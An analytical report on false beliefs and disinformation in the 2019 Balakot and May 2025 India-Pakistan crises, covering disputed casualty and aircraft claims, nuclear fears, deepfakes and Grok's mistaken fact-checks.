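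On 28 February President Donald Trump, in Hanoi for a summit with North Korea, said he had received "reasonably decent" news and that the face-off would be coming to an end, according to the Indian news site The Wire (2019). Prime Minister Imran Khan told Pakistan's parliament the same day that he would release Varthaman as a peace gesture. The pilot crossed back into India on 1 March.

### The number killed at Balakot

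Gokhale said the raid had eliminated "a very large number" of militants, trainers and commanders. Another senior official told reporters that about 300 had died, and on 3 March Amit Shah, president of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party, said more than 250. According to Yusuf and Zeb, the Indian air force gave a figure of more than 350. Pakistan said nobody had died.

Reuters reporters visited the area on the day of the raid and again two days later. According to their account in Arab News, *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019), villagers showed them four craters and some splintered pines on the slopes below the school. One man said only trees and a crow had died. Staff at two local medical centres had seen no casualties.

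The first satellite evidence was just as unfavourable to India. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council group in Washington that investigates such claims with public evidence, located the craters within two days and questioned the raid's success in *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019). A sharp image taken on 27 February, which its supplier, European Space Imaging, published in *Satellite Imagery confirms India missed target in Pakistan airstrike* (2019), showed no damage to the buildings. Another from 4 March, with details as small as 72 centimetres, showed at least six buildings standing, with no scorch marks or visible holes in their roofs. Jeffrey Lewis, who examined it for Reuters, said that bombs of the size Indian officials had described should have left obvious damage.

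*India's strike on Balakot*, an article by three analysts in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, suggested that a single error caused the Indian bombs to miss. Unnamed Indian officers had said that the jets used the SPICE 2000, an Israeli guidance kit that normally brings a bomb within about three metres of its target. The article identified three impact sites, all much farther from their targets than that. The bombs had missed by similar distances and in almost the same direction.

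The analysts suggested an error in height as one of several possible explanations. Satellite navigation systems measure height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps give it above sea level, and in north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by about 33 metres. Because the bombs glide in at a slant, if someone had entered a height 33 metres too great, each bomb would have flown accurately to a point above a roof, continued past the building and hit the slope beyond. When the analysts traced the paths backwards, the lines pointed towards the place where India said it had released the bombs. An Indian rebuttal in ThePrint objected that the air force would certainly have calibrated its systems and practised such strikes.

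Indian defenders of the raid also argued that the bombs had hit, saying the air force had used a version with less explosive that pierces a roof and kills the people inside but leaves the walls standing. The ASPI analysts thought even that version would have left damage visible from space. According to The Citizen's *Jane's Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*, the defence publisher Jane's reached the same conclusion about a smaller bomb mentioned in Indian media.

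Vinayak Bhat (2025), a retired colonel and imagery analyst, gave the most detailed Indian reply in *Op Sindoor*. He argued that the entry holes were less than a metre wide, only two or three pixels in the best commercial images, and that Pakistani soldiers had patched the iron roofs within hours. He also compared Balakot with buildings at Muridke that India struck in 2025, where ground photographs showed damage that was hard to see from above.

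Pakistan's conduct gave some grounds for suspicion. The army twice called off visits by journalists, citing security, and took eight of them to the school only after more than a month. Even then, tarpaulins covered some areas, according to Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019).

Bhat shows that satellite images can miss a bomb that went through a roof, so they cannot rule out a small strike that Pakistan concealed. But hundreds of deaths would have left wounded survivors, burials and grieving relatives, and nobody has produced evidence of any. Indian media said that the government had images proving that 80 per cent of the bombs had hit, but The War Zone's *We Cut Through The Conflicting Claims And Misinformation Surrounding India's Strikes* noted that India had not published them. No public evidence therefore supports the official death toll, and the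 craters on the hillside are good evidence that at least some of the bombs missed.

Pakistan's leaders controlled the site and could have known the truth by the morning of 26 February. Many Indians believed the official toll for much longer, and their government never formally withdrew it. Yusuf and Zeb write that India shifted to describing the raid as a show of resolve, and that its foreign minister later acknowledged that no Pakistani citizens had died, though she may have been referring only to bystanders.

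It is harder to say what Indian leaders believed. The air force chief, B. S. Dhanoa, said, "If we plan to hit the target, we hit the target." He was inferring success from the plan, which suggests he may have sincerely believed the strike had succeeded without having seen the damage.

### The Pakistani F-16

India admitted losing the MiG-21 but said that Varthaman had first shot down a Pakistani F-16, a newer and much more capable American-built fighter. Pakistan denied losing any aircraft. Photographs of wreckage soon circulated in India as proof that an F-16 had been shot down. The investigative group Bellingcat compared one of the pictured parts, which news outlets had presented as part of an F-16, with both types of aircraft and found that it came from the MiG-21's tail (*Falcon vs Bison*, 2019).

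DFRLab's *Indian Plane Shot Down Over Pakistan in February* (2019) traced the debris to two places about 1.5 kilometres apart and used rivet lines, tail parts and the serial number CU-2328 to match it to a single MiG-21. Indian media said that Varthaman had fired an R-73, a short-range heat-seeking missile. A MiG-21 carries four missiles, often two R-73s and two longer-range R-77s. The wreckage seemed to include two of each, which would mean he had fired none. But one of the R-73s appeared only in a photograph posted on 17 March, and DFRLab could not rule out that someone had added it to the evidence.

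In April 2019 the American magazine Foreign Policy, citing two unnamed American defence officials, reported that US personnel had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. Time carried a Bloomberg dispatch that called India's claim to have shot one down apparently untrue. The Pentagon never publicly confirmed the count, and a spokesman told Indian media that he was unaware of any investigation. But *Did India shoot down a Pakistani F-16 in February?* (2019), by Sameer Lalwani and Emily Tallo in Good Authority, noted that no American official had leaked a contrary account. They thought Washington would have preferred India to do well in the fight, which gave officials little reason to invent a count that embarrassed it. However, the United States does have some interest in the reputation of the aircraft it makes.

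The Indian Air Force responded on 8 April with two radar images and what it called "irrefutable evidence", The Hindu reported. The first image shows Pakistani jets near an Indian one, and in the second, one of the Pakistani jets has disappeared. The War Zone (2019) judged the evidence far from irrefutable. An aircraft can disappear from radar because it has crashed, or because it has dived or turned so that the radar loses it.

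Defence Minister Nirmala Sitharaman pointed instead to a piece of a missile that only an F-16 could have fired, according to Scroll.in. The fragment is good evidence that Pakistan used F-16s in the battle, but not that one was shot down. She made both claims at an election rally, where listeners could easily miss the difference.

Khalid Umar, a lawyer in London, wrote on Facebook that relatives had privately told him about a Pakistani airman named Shahaz-ud-Din who had died after India shot down his F-16. The Indian website Firstpost published the story on 2 March, and Asia Times (2019) traced the rumour to Umar's post.

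No independent evidence shows that an F-16 was shot down, and the wreckage and the reported count of Pakistan's F-16s both suggest that none was. India maintains its claim, and in November 2021 it gave Varthaman the Vir Chakra, a gallantry medal, for the claimed shootdown.

Pakistan made a similar claim on 27 February, when it said it had shot down two Indian aircraft. Pakistani accounts identify the second as a Su-30, but DFRLab found no evidence of that loss either. Yusuf and Zeb, writing seven years later, still relay a Pakistani journalist's report that the Su-30 crashed at Pathankot air base on its way back.

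### Two pilots and a helicopter

Ghafoor announced on 27 February that Pakistan held two Indian pilots, one of them in a military hospital. That evening he corrected the number to one, Varthaman. Confused reports from the crash area had probably misled him, since Pakistan had little reason to lie about prisoners it would have to produce within days. Wreckage from the single jet had fallen in two places, and two reports of the same pilot could easily have been mistaken for reports of two pilots.

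The Pakistani public believed the wrong number for a few hours, but the dispute continued in India after the correction. Air Vice Marshal R. G. K. Kapoor cited Ghafoor's statements as support for the F-16 claim, according to Scroll.in's *IAF says it has 'irrefutable proof' that Pakistan used F-16 jets* (2019). Indians who accept this argument think the second pilot was a Pakistani whom local people had mistaken for an Indian, and that the army then hid him. Bhat, by contrast, treats Ghafoor's announcement as plain disinformation.

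A more serious loss was an Indian Mi-17 helicopter, which crashed at Budgam, near Srinagar, during the air battle, killing the six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. An Indian air defence missile had brought it down. By mid-April, press reports had attributed the crash to friendly fire, and Lalwani and Tallo included it in their account of India's losses in the crisis. The Indian air force did not acknowledge the error until 4 October 2019, when its new chief, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, called it a big mistake.

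Indian voters thus went to the polls without an official explanation. Air force investigators must have known the likely cause much earlier, because they had the missile unit's records. If Indian commanders had blamed Pakistan for the crash during the battle, the seven deaths would have given them another reason to retaliate that night.

### Missile threats and nuclear fears

India considered retaliating. On the night of 27 February, according to Bisaria's later account in The Free Press Journal, it had nine missiles aimed at Pakistan. Yusuf and Zeb cite Indian media reports of six targets. Lewis, in his essay for the American non-profit NTI, gives a third figure, twelve, and asks whether Modi was bluffing. At the time, India publicly denied deploying any missiles, but Modi later boasted at rallies that Pakistan had avoided a "night of murder" by returning the pilot.

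Pakistani officials also say that the threat was real and that Khan was ready to reply "three times over". A columnist in the Pakistani newspaper The News International (2024) dismissed the nine missiles as fiction for Modi's next election campaign. Yusuf and Zeb report two versions of how Islamabad learned of the plan. In one, Bolton warned Pakistan that India would fire unless it released the pilot by a deadline. In the other, Pakistani intelligence discovered the plan and Pakistan alerted the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Khan tried to telephone Modi that night, but the Indian side declined the call and told him to send any urgent message through Bisaria.

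Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state during the crisis, recalls in his memoir, *Never Give an Inch* (2023), quoted in The Wire (2023), that he was in Hanoi with Trump when an aide woke him to speak to his Indian counterpart, who believed that Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons for a strike and said that India was considering an escalation of its own. Pompeo asked him to do nothing for the moment. He then reached General Qamar Javed Bajwa, Pakistan's army chief, who said the report was untrue and, according to Pompeo, believed that India was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pompeo wrote that American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war.

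Pompeo's account has weaknesses. It refers to his Indian counterpart as "he", but India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. He may have meant Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, with whom he said he worked much more closely. Pompeo also admitted that he did not know precisely how close India and Pakistan had come to nuclear war.

Bolton took part in the same calls and remembered them less dramatically. In passages quoted by ThePrint, he describes hours of phone calls about a "ballooning crisis", which passed "perhaps because, in substance, there never really had been one". His account still supports part of Pompeo's, because he says the acting defence secretary and the top American general had asked to talk about the crisis that night.

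Yusuf and Zeb contradict Pompeo, writing that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat that India would fit nuclear warheads to its missiles. They also found no public evidence of Pakistani nuclear preparations during this crisis. Yusuf had not yet joined the government in February 2019, so he was relying on what others told him. The Pakistani think tank CISS blamed Indian diplomats for misinforming Washington. The Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis* called the nuclear risk "extremely low", although it described the two countries as on the brink of major war.

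Both fears could have come from real events. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, had met on 27 February, and Ghafoor had told journalists, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". He was probably trying to show resolve and get foreign governments to restrain India, but an Indian official could have mistaken the meeting for a step towards using the weapons. India was reportedly readying missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

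Indian and Pakistani officials may also have exaggerated their fears to Pompeo, since each side wanted the United States to pressure the other. Without records of the calls, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials misjudged the threat or overstated it as a bargaining tactic.

If Pompeo is right, a small number of officials held the false beliefs for a few hours, and the public learned of them four years later. American diplomats corrected these beliefs by speaking to both governments. India and Pakistan had no such conversation with each other, although Khan had sought one.

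The two governments also disagree about why Pakistan released the pilot. Bisaria says India's threat forced Pakistan to do so. Yusuf and Zeb say Bajwa proposed the release and that Pakistan, having shown it could hit back, wanted to stop while it had the advantage. Each government could therefore claim victory, and McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, counts such face-saving narratives among the factors that limit escalation.

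### Claims that outlived the crisis

Some Indian politicians asked for proof during the crisis. On 28 February, Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, said people wanted to know how many had died and where the bombs had fallen. She said she supported the armed forces but did not want a war fought to win an election. Three days later, Modi told a rally that people who demanded evidence were cheering India's enemies. After that, an official who questioned the death toll or the F-16 claim would have been contradicting the prime minister in the middle of a campaign.

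False beliefs about 2019 could still affect decisions in a later crisis. An Indian leader who thought that the raid had killed hundreds of militants and that an old MiG had shot down an F-16 would probably underestimate the risks of striking again. Lalwani and Tallo worried instead that India's poor showing might encourage Pakistan to behave more aggressively. Yusuf and Zeb think Pakistan may also have concluded that it could control escalation without American help.

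The Indian government handled evidence differently when it struck Pakistan again in May 2025, releasing video and satellite imagery of the targets. An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment saw this as a lesson learned from Balakot.

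## The four days of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for about 87 hours between 7 and 10 May 2025, using drones and missiles against each other in ways they never had before. Millions of people saw false reports of the fighting, some made with AI. These reports seem to have had much less influence on military decision-makers, who were mostly reacting to real attacks, although the two sides often disagreed about who had attacked first.

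### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a "false flag" operation staged by India. Christopher Clary noted in a Stimson Center paper, published 18 days after the ceasefire, that India had released little evidence linking Pakistan to the group. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway, because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

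Pakistan offered to take part in a neutral investigation, and India refused. McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers for the London think tank BASIC. Some of the Indians said the inquiry after the 2008 Mumbai attack had left them with no faith in another one.

On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which has divided the Indus basin's rivers between the two countries since 1960. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war and respond with "full force across the complete spectrum of national power". *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) interprets this as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Pakistan also appointed its intelligence chief as national security adviser, which gave India's adviser a counterpart to talk to. Pakistani ministers later said the two men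 were in contact, but the Pakistani military then said they had not spoken directly.

Shortly after 1 am on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, including two deep in Pakistani Punjab, at Muridke and Bahawalpur. It did not strike Pakistani military targets. By its own account, it used the military hotline to say that it would stop there if Pakistan did.

Pakistan reported 31 deaths in a press release of 8 May that Kimball and Liang cite. By 13 May it had raised the figure to 40, including 15 children. India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly moved people out of likely targets.

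### The aircraft India lost

Pakistan announced that its air force had shot down five Indian jets, and later raised the number to six. Clary found good evidence for some losses and thought the true figure could be as high as four. The Washington Post located three crash sites in India and identified wreckage from a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, French-built jets that Pakistan does not fly. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan had shot down at least two jets, and a French intelligence official confirmed to CNN that India had lost one Rafale.

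For weeks India neither confirmed nor denied any losses. It said it had shot down Pakistani aircraft, but Clary found no evidence for this. Pakistan probably used Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles, although a retired Indian general thought a ground-based missile more likely. Clary does not rule out friendly fire, which had brought down the Indian helicopter at Budgam in 2019.

India may have lost the aircraft partly because it was trying to limit the conflict. An air force would normally attack the enemy's air defences first, but that would have killed Pakistani soldiers on the first night. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May, because India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough.

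### Attacks that Pakistan denied

India said Pakistan had launched drones and missiles at 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. Pakistan's military denied this and continued to deny such attacks until the last night of the fighting. There are videos and eyewitness accounts of Indian air defences firing on both nights. Clary found no photographs of drone wreckage in India from either morning, but still thinks attacks took place.

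India replied on the morning of 8 May with Israeli-made drones aimed at Pakistani air defence radars. It said it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's government had told its people that it had not attacked India, so the drones over Lahore and Karachi looked to Pakistanis like fresh aggression. Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before, apparently unaware that it had.

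An official denial was enough to cause this misperception, without any fabricated video. Pakistan's leaders did not share the misperception because they knew what they had launched, but they had made their own public angrier.

### The last night and the ceasefire

American officials became alarmed before the heaviest fighting began. On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". Around noon in Washington the next day (9 pm in Pakistan), he phoned Modi to warn that dramatic escalation was highly likely. Officials told CNN that alarming intelligence had prompted the call, but they did not describe it.

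Clary suggests that American agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the state of its nuclear stockpile. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that the agencies believed India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile. The New York Times linked the alarm to India's strike on Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad. But that strike came about five hours after Vance's call, so it can only have added to a concern officials already had.

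It is unclear who fired first that night. Clary quotes an Indian briefing that put the first Pakistani missile attacks on Indian air bases at 1.40 am Indian time. McClafferty's chronology has India's strikes on Pakistani bases starting at the same minute. About half an hour later Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman, announced that India had fired six missiles that all landed in Indian Punjab, five of them on Amritsar. Clary found no evidence that this happened. He thinks Chaudhry may have been preparing a pretext for Pakistan's own missiles, or Pakistan may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack.

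The table combines Clary's and McClafferty's timings for the final day. Pakistani time is half an hour behind.

| Indian time, 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | India intercepts a missile, probably a Pakistani Fatah-II, near Sirsa |
| 1.40 am | Missile attacks on air bases begin, by one side or the other |
| 2.15 am | Chaudhry announces that Indian missiles have hit Indian soil |
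| 2.30 to 3 am | Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base |
| 8 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| About 8.30 am | Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has spoken to General Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief |
| 9.15 am | Pakistan's director of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| 11 am | Pakistan's defence minister denies that anyone has scheduled a meeting |
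| 1.15 pm | The two directors speak briefly |
| 3.30 pm | They speak again and agree to stop firing |
| 5 pm | The ceasefire takes effect |
| 5.25 pm | President Donald Trump announces it |

India attacked at least 11 sites that night. Commercial satellite images confirm strikes at most of the air bases India named, though Jeffrey Lewis judged that the damage would not disable the bases. Pakistan claimed to have done major damage to 15 Indian air bases and destroyed part of an S-400, a Russian-made air defence system. Clary found no images that supported either claim. India admitted limited damage at four places.

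The governments also disagree about who asked for the ceasefire. India says Pakistan did, on the afternoon of 10 May. In remarks that Kimball and Liang quote, Chaudhry said that India had asked first, after the fighting of 8 and 9 May, and that Pakistan had wanted to retaliate before answering. Pakistan thanked the United States for its help, while India insisted that the two countries had settled it between themselves.

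### How researchers counted the false reports

Three organisations collected misleading posts about the conflict, each by a different method. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington, began with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The researchers drew up hashtags and keywords in English, Hindi and Urdu and used them to gather 1,200 posts. They also studied 437 posts on X, 179 of them from verified accounts. Only 73 of the 437, about one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users.

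The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) covers only X from 6 to 11 May. The analysts chose false claims by hand and then looked for the versions with the largest audiences. Their examples show how far popular falsehoods spread, but not how common falsehoods were.

The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, gathered about 1,100 posts from six platforms between May and December 2025. Khan, Khan and colleagues, in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, counted hate speech and sexual abuse of women alongside false claims, so not all of the posts are false reports. Most came from Indian accounts. CSOH supplied the Indian data, so the two groups' collections are not independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

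The Foundation's researchers say they did not try to measure how common disinformation was or how it affected public opinion. They also could not see private messages on WhatsApp and Telegram. One business coach's channel accounted for 48.5 million of the roughly 48.9 million views across the 17 YouTube channels they list.

None of the three organisations published a count of false reports by type. The best available comparison uses view counts for individual posts on X.

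| False report | What people saw | Made with AI? | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes ruin Rawalpindi's cricket stadium | Invented image | Yes | 9.6 million | CSOH |
| The Indian navy attacks Karachi port | A plane crash in Philadelphia | No | 2.9 million | ISD |
| Pakistan shows off its military response | A montage with a clip from the game Arma 3 | No | 2.4 million | ISD |
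| India shoots down Pakistani jets over Bhuj | A flight simulator | No | 2.2 million | CSOH |
| Karachi's "entire port is in ashes" | A written claim | No | 2 million | ISD |
| Chaudhry admits losing two jets | Deepfake video | Yes | 824,800 | ISD |
| Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | Deepfake video | Yes | 793,300 | ISD |
| Pakistan downs a Rafale | A photograph of a different jet, from 2024 | No | 611,300 | ISD |

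The most viewed item either organisation recorded was AI-made, while most of the others used old videos or computer game footage. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person may account for several views.

### False reports that did not need AI

Old footage was the most common kind of false material from both countries, according to CSOH. Indian accounts and news channels presented footage of Israeli bombing in Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan. Pakistani accounts used footage of an oil tanker explosion in Dubai as proof of attacks on Indian bases, and blamed an Indian drone for an unrelated fire at Islamabad's Faisal Mosque.

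The photograph of the crashed "Rafale" actually showed an Indian MiG-29 that had crashed in 2024, and a Community Note corrected the error within ten minutes. But India very probably did lose a Rafale that night. Readers who took the correction to mean that there had been no crash would have rejected a report that was probably true because it came with the wrong picture. The note had disappeared by 27 May, and ISD found no explanation.

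Video game clips were popular because they looked like combat filmed from a cockpit, and users added captions and patriotic music. Even the Pakistani government's official account posted the Arma 3 montage, on 8 May. A Community Note appeared more than 20 hours later.

Forged documents were rarer. CSOH describes a fake government press release claiming that former prime minister Imran Khan had been murdered in prison, and a fake government letter about a radiation leak.

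Television channels made some of these stories more credible by reporting them as news. In India, Zee News, News18 India and others falsely reported that officers had arrested General Munir in a coup and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. Several channels described Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a teacher killed by Pakistani shelling in Poonch, as a terrorist, and the local police had to correct them. Pakistani channels, including Samaa TV and Dunya News, also broadcast unverified claims with misleading pictures.

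The Karachi port story spread furthest. An Indian account declared on 8 May that the port was in ashes, although no attack had taken place. Other accounts posted images of the Philadelphia crash and an Indian aircraft carrier. ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels reported the attack based on such posts, and Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, shared the story. On 9 May the port's own account said that the port had suffered heavy damage, but the port authority said that hackers had written the message.

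Some people spread such stories on purpose. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers, wrote: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." It told its readers to bury anything that harmed India, even if true. Pakistan's government lifted its ban on X as the fighting began, and the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa described this as a way to counter India's narrative.

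### What AI added

The deepfake of Chaudhry was probably the most useful for misleading people. Its makers altered footage from 2024 so that he appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighters. People tend to trust an admission that damages the speaker, and Chaudhry was giving real briefings on television at the time. The Indian channel Sudarshan News and an Indian journalist both shared the clip. ISD found no Community Note on either of the two most popular copies, although analysts had confirmed that the clip was fake.

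By contrast, X labelled every copy of the Trump deepfake as manipulated, and the leading post received a Community Note within a day. ISD suggests that Trump's fame made the fake easier for users and software to identify. If so, labelling may work worst on deepfakes of the less famous generals and spokesmen who matter most in a regional crisis.

Other AI-made items showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat, Modi ordering Munir to sign the ceasefire, and a British newspaper page praising the Pakistan Air Force. McClafferty also mentions fabricated clips of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan. Pakistani accounts circulated a long series of images of Shivangi Singh, an Indian fighter pilot, in captivity. Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation found that many were sexual. Officials on both sides said that Pakistan had not captured her. In 2019, Pakistan had similarly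 had to withdraw a claim that it held a second prisoner.

Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, what was real. The Indian armed forces also had to respond to false stories, which General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, estimated took 15 per cent of their time. His estimate does not show that any commander believed a false report. It does suggest that drafting denials left officers less time for other work, an effect the three organisations could not have measured.

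### Kirana Hills

The most alarming rumour was that India had hit a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. India had bombed Sargodha air base on 10 May, which made the story more believable. Clary traces it to unclear video of an explosion in hilly country and to false claims of a radiation leak. At least one of the clips dated from 2015.

The Indian Air Force denied the strike. The denial is somewhat credible because the air force was publicising its other attacks at the time and had released images of nine sites, but it would also have had good reason to hide an attack on a nuclear site. Clary found no evidence that India had hit the hills. Some of McClafferty's interviewees believed that both countries had kept to their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

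Posts about the leak surged on the night of 12 May. CSOH found that several large Indian accounts posted nearly identical text about a medical emergency in Pakistan at around midnight. They illustrated it with hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic, and one added the forged letter. Researchers at the Digital Rights Foundation write that such claims caused widespread panic, but they do not measure it. The ceasefire had begun on 10 May, so these posts cannot have influenced any decision during the fighting.

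It might have mattered if it had come earlier. Pakistani commanders could have checked the site themselves, but an Indian leader would have had to rely on intelligence. If he had believed that Pakistan had just lost part of its arsenal, he might have thought another attack safer than it was.

### The meeting that Pakistan announced and then denied

At 7.30 am Pakistan time on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing the military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later Defence Minister Khawaja Asif said that nobody had scheduled one.

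The report may have been accurate when Reuters published it. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders probably dropped the meeting to gain time for the ceasefire Rubio was arranging with them. He also thinks the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir. The Pakistani military, not an anonymous account, had put out the story, and the meeting would have been the most open nuclear signal of the four days.

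An Indian analyst who accepted the first report at 8 am would not have made a verification error, because it came from Pakistan's military. He would have erred later if he had missed the denial or taken it for a trick. In 2019 the Authority really did meet, and Pakistan made sure that India knew.

### Seconds to judge a missile at Nur Khan

Nobody disputes that India hit Nur Khan air base. The base is in the same military area as the Strategic Plans Division, Pakistan's nuclear planning body, although Clary puts the Division's offices more than a kilometre away. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that hitting a target near a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities. McClafferty calls the strike the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis, because Pakistan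 could have seen it as practice for destroying its nuclear command.

Rana Sanaullah, the prime minister's adviser, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. That is plausible if radar picked the missile up late. A BrahMos would cover roughly 30 to 45 kilometres in that time. But the short warning time does little to explain how Pakistan reached its decision, because radar could not have identified the warhead even with an extra minute.

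Pakistani officers must have relied on what they already knew. India had used conventional missiles for three days and had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and neither army was preparing to invade. Their judgement was right, and Pakistan waited for the impact. But it depended on beliefs they had formed earlier, which false reports could have distorted.

Clary thinks the available evidence cannot show whether Pakistan understood India's signal. Indian media have reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistani commanders feared that India would attack their command system next.

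### Could disinformation have widened the war?

Wan made the strongest claim about AI's role in the crisis, writing for SIPRI in January 2026 that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict" and that a direct nuclear confrontation was possible. He based this on an article about sensational broadcasts in both countries and on General Chauhan's remarks. These sources show that there were a great many false reports, but not that a leader believed one and was ready to act on it.

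Wan also overstates AI's role in the false reports. CSOH describes six false stories that Indian news outlets ran, and none of them depended on AI-made pictures. The outlets used old footage, misidentified a dead man or reported things that had not happened. AI-made clips did reach some broadcasters, as the Chaudhry video shows. But more channels fell for the Karachi port story, which did not depend on AI, than for any fabricated video that ISD or CSOH recorded.

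The known reasons for the main military decisions were real events. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said India's leaders chose to hit the air bases after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. He had an interest in making India's decision look like a response, but the drones were real. Pakistan fired its missiles after Indian strikes that nobody denies. Many of the popular fabrications could not have fooled the people they were about, since General Munir knew he was not under arrest and officials in Karachi could check their port themselves.

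Some evidence points the other way. Rijiju may have believed the story he shared. Indian and Pakistani interviewees told McClafferty that the volume of contradictory reports had made it hard to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to Modi's government, reported that at 10.38 am on 10 May Pakistani officers used the hotline to raise fears of an imminent attack on Karachi port. India's navy was at sea and could have attacked, so the officers had a better reason for concern than Indian television reports. Clary is unsure whether the call took place as Gupta described.

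In SIPRI's own later assessment, Kristensen and Korda concluded that both governments had deliberately kept the conflict conventional, which also counts against Wan's wording. McClafferty likewise found that leaders had escalated mainly by choice. She writes that disinformation could have sped up an inadvertent escalation, but not that it did. Clary notes that neither side sent ground forces across the border south of Kashmir or flew manned aircraft into the other's airspace.

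Leaders can hold back only from dangers they recognise, so deliberate restraint does not fully answer Wan's argument. A longer war would have given false reports more time to reach them, and tired officers less time to check those reports. Disinformation could have made the crisis worse, but the public record does not support saying that it could "easily" have done so.

Wan's more modest warning, that better fabrications might one day confuse leaders about the battlefield itself, is easier to accept. In May 2025, though, the clearest cases of official confusion came from governments. Pakistan denied its drone attacks, announced Indian missile strikes on Amritsar that had not happened, and withdrew its report of a nuclear meeting. India stayed silent about its lost aircraft while its citizens argued over misidentified photographs.

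A mistaken belief may even have helped end the fighting. Munir seems to have agreed to seek a ceasefire within hours of Pakistan's missile launches, before anyone could have assessed most of the damage. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders may have felt they had struck back and proved their point, although their missiles and drones had done little visible harm. If they had known this by the morning of 10 May, they might have wanted another night of fighting.

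## Chatbots as fact-checkers in wartime

During the fighting of May 2025, X users who doubted a video could ask Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had added to the platform two months earlier. They replied to the post, tagged Grok and asked something like "is this true?", and an answer usually appeared within minutes. Some of those answers confirmed false reports. Researchers have since measured how often chatbots make such errors, but much of their evidence comes from 2025 models and is a poor guide to newer ones.

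### Grok's answers in May 2025

The clearest error involved the deepfake in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Chaudhry, seemed to admit losing two fighters. On 8 May a user tagged Grok under a copy of the video. Grok replied that the clip appeared to come from an official press conference, that there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated", and that the content matched official statements in the news. Chowdhury (2025) described the exchange in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*, written for BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site.

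Chowdhury found several more mistakes. Grok misidentified a dogfight from a video game as real footage of the Indian operation, and an old video of wildfires in Chile as an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. It also labeled as genuine two altered photographs that appeared to show Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, with a YouTuber whom Indian police had arrested on accusations of spying for Pakistan. That error did not concern the battlefield, but in a crisis it could make it riskier for an opposition politician to question the government.

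According to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025), an AFP news agency dispatch, Grok also identified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan air base. It said that a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to the Indian strikes. India did hit Nur Khan, but the footage gave a false picture of the strike. The base is close to Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, so a mistake about the scale of the damage could matter a good deal. Scale is one of the few clues to whether an attacker meant to send a warning or to destroy something.

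Chowdhury also found that many of Grok's answers were accurate. Fact-checkers look for mistakes, and neither article counted the correct replies, so these examples don't show how often such errors occurred.

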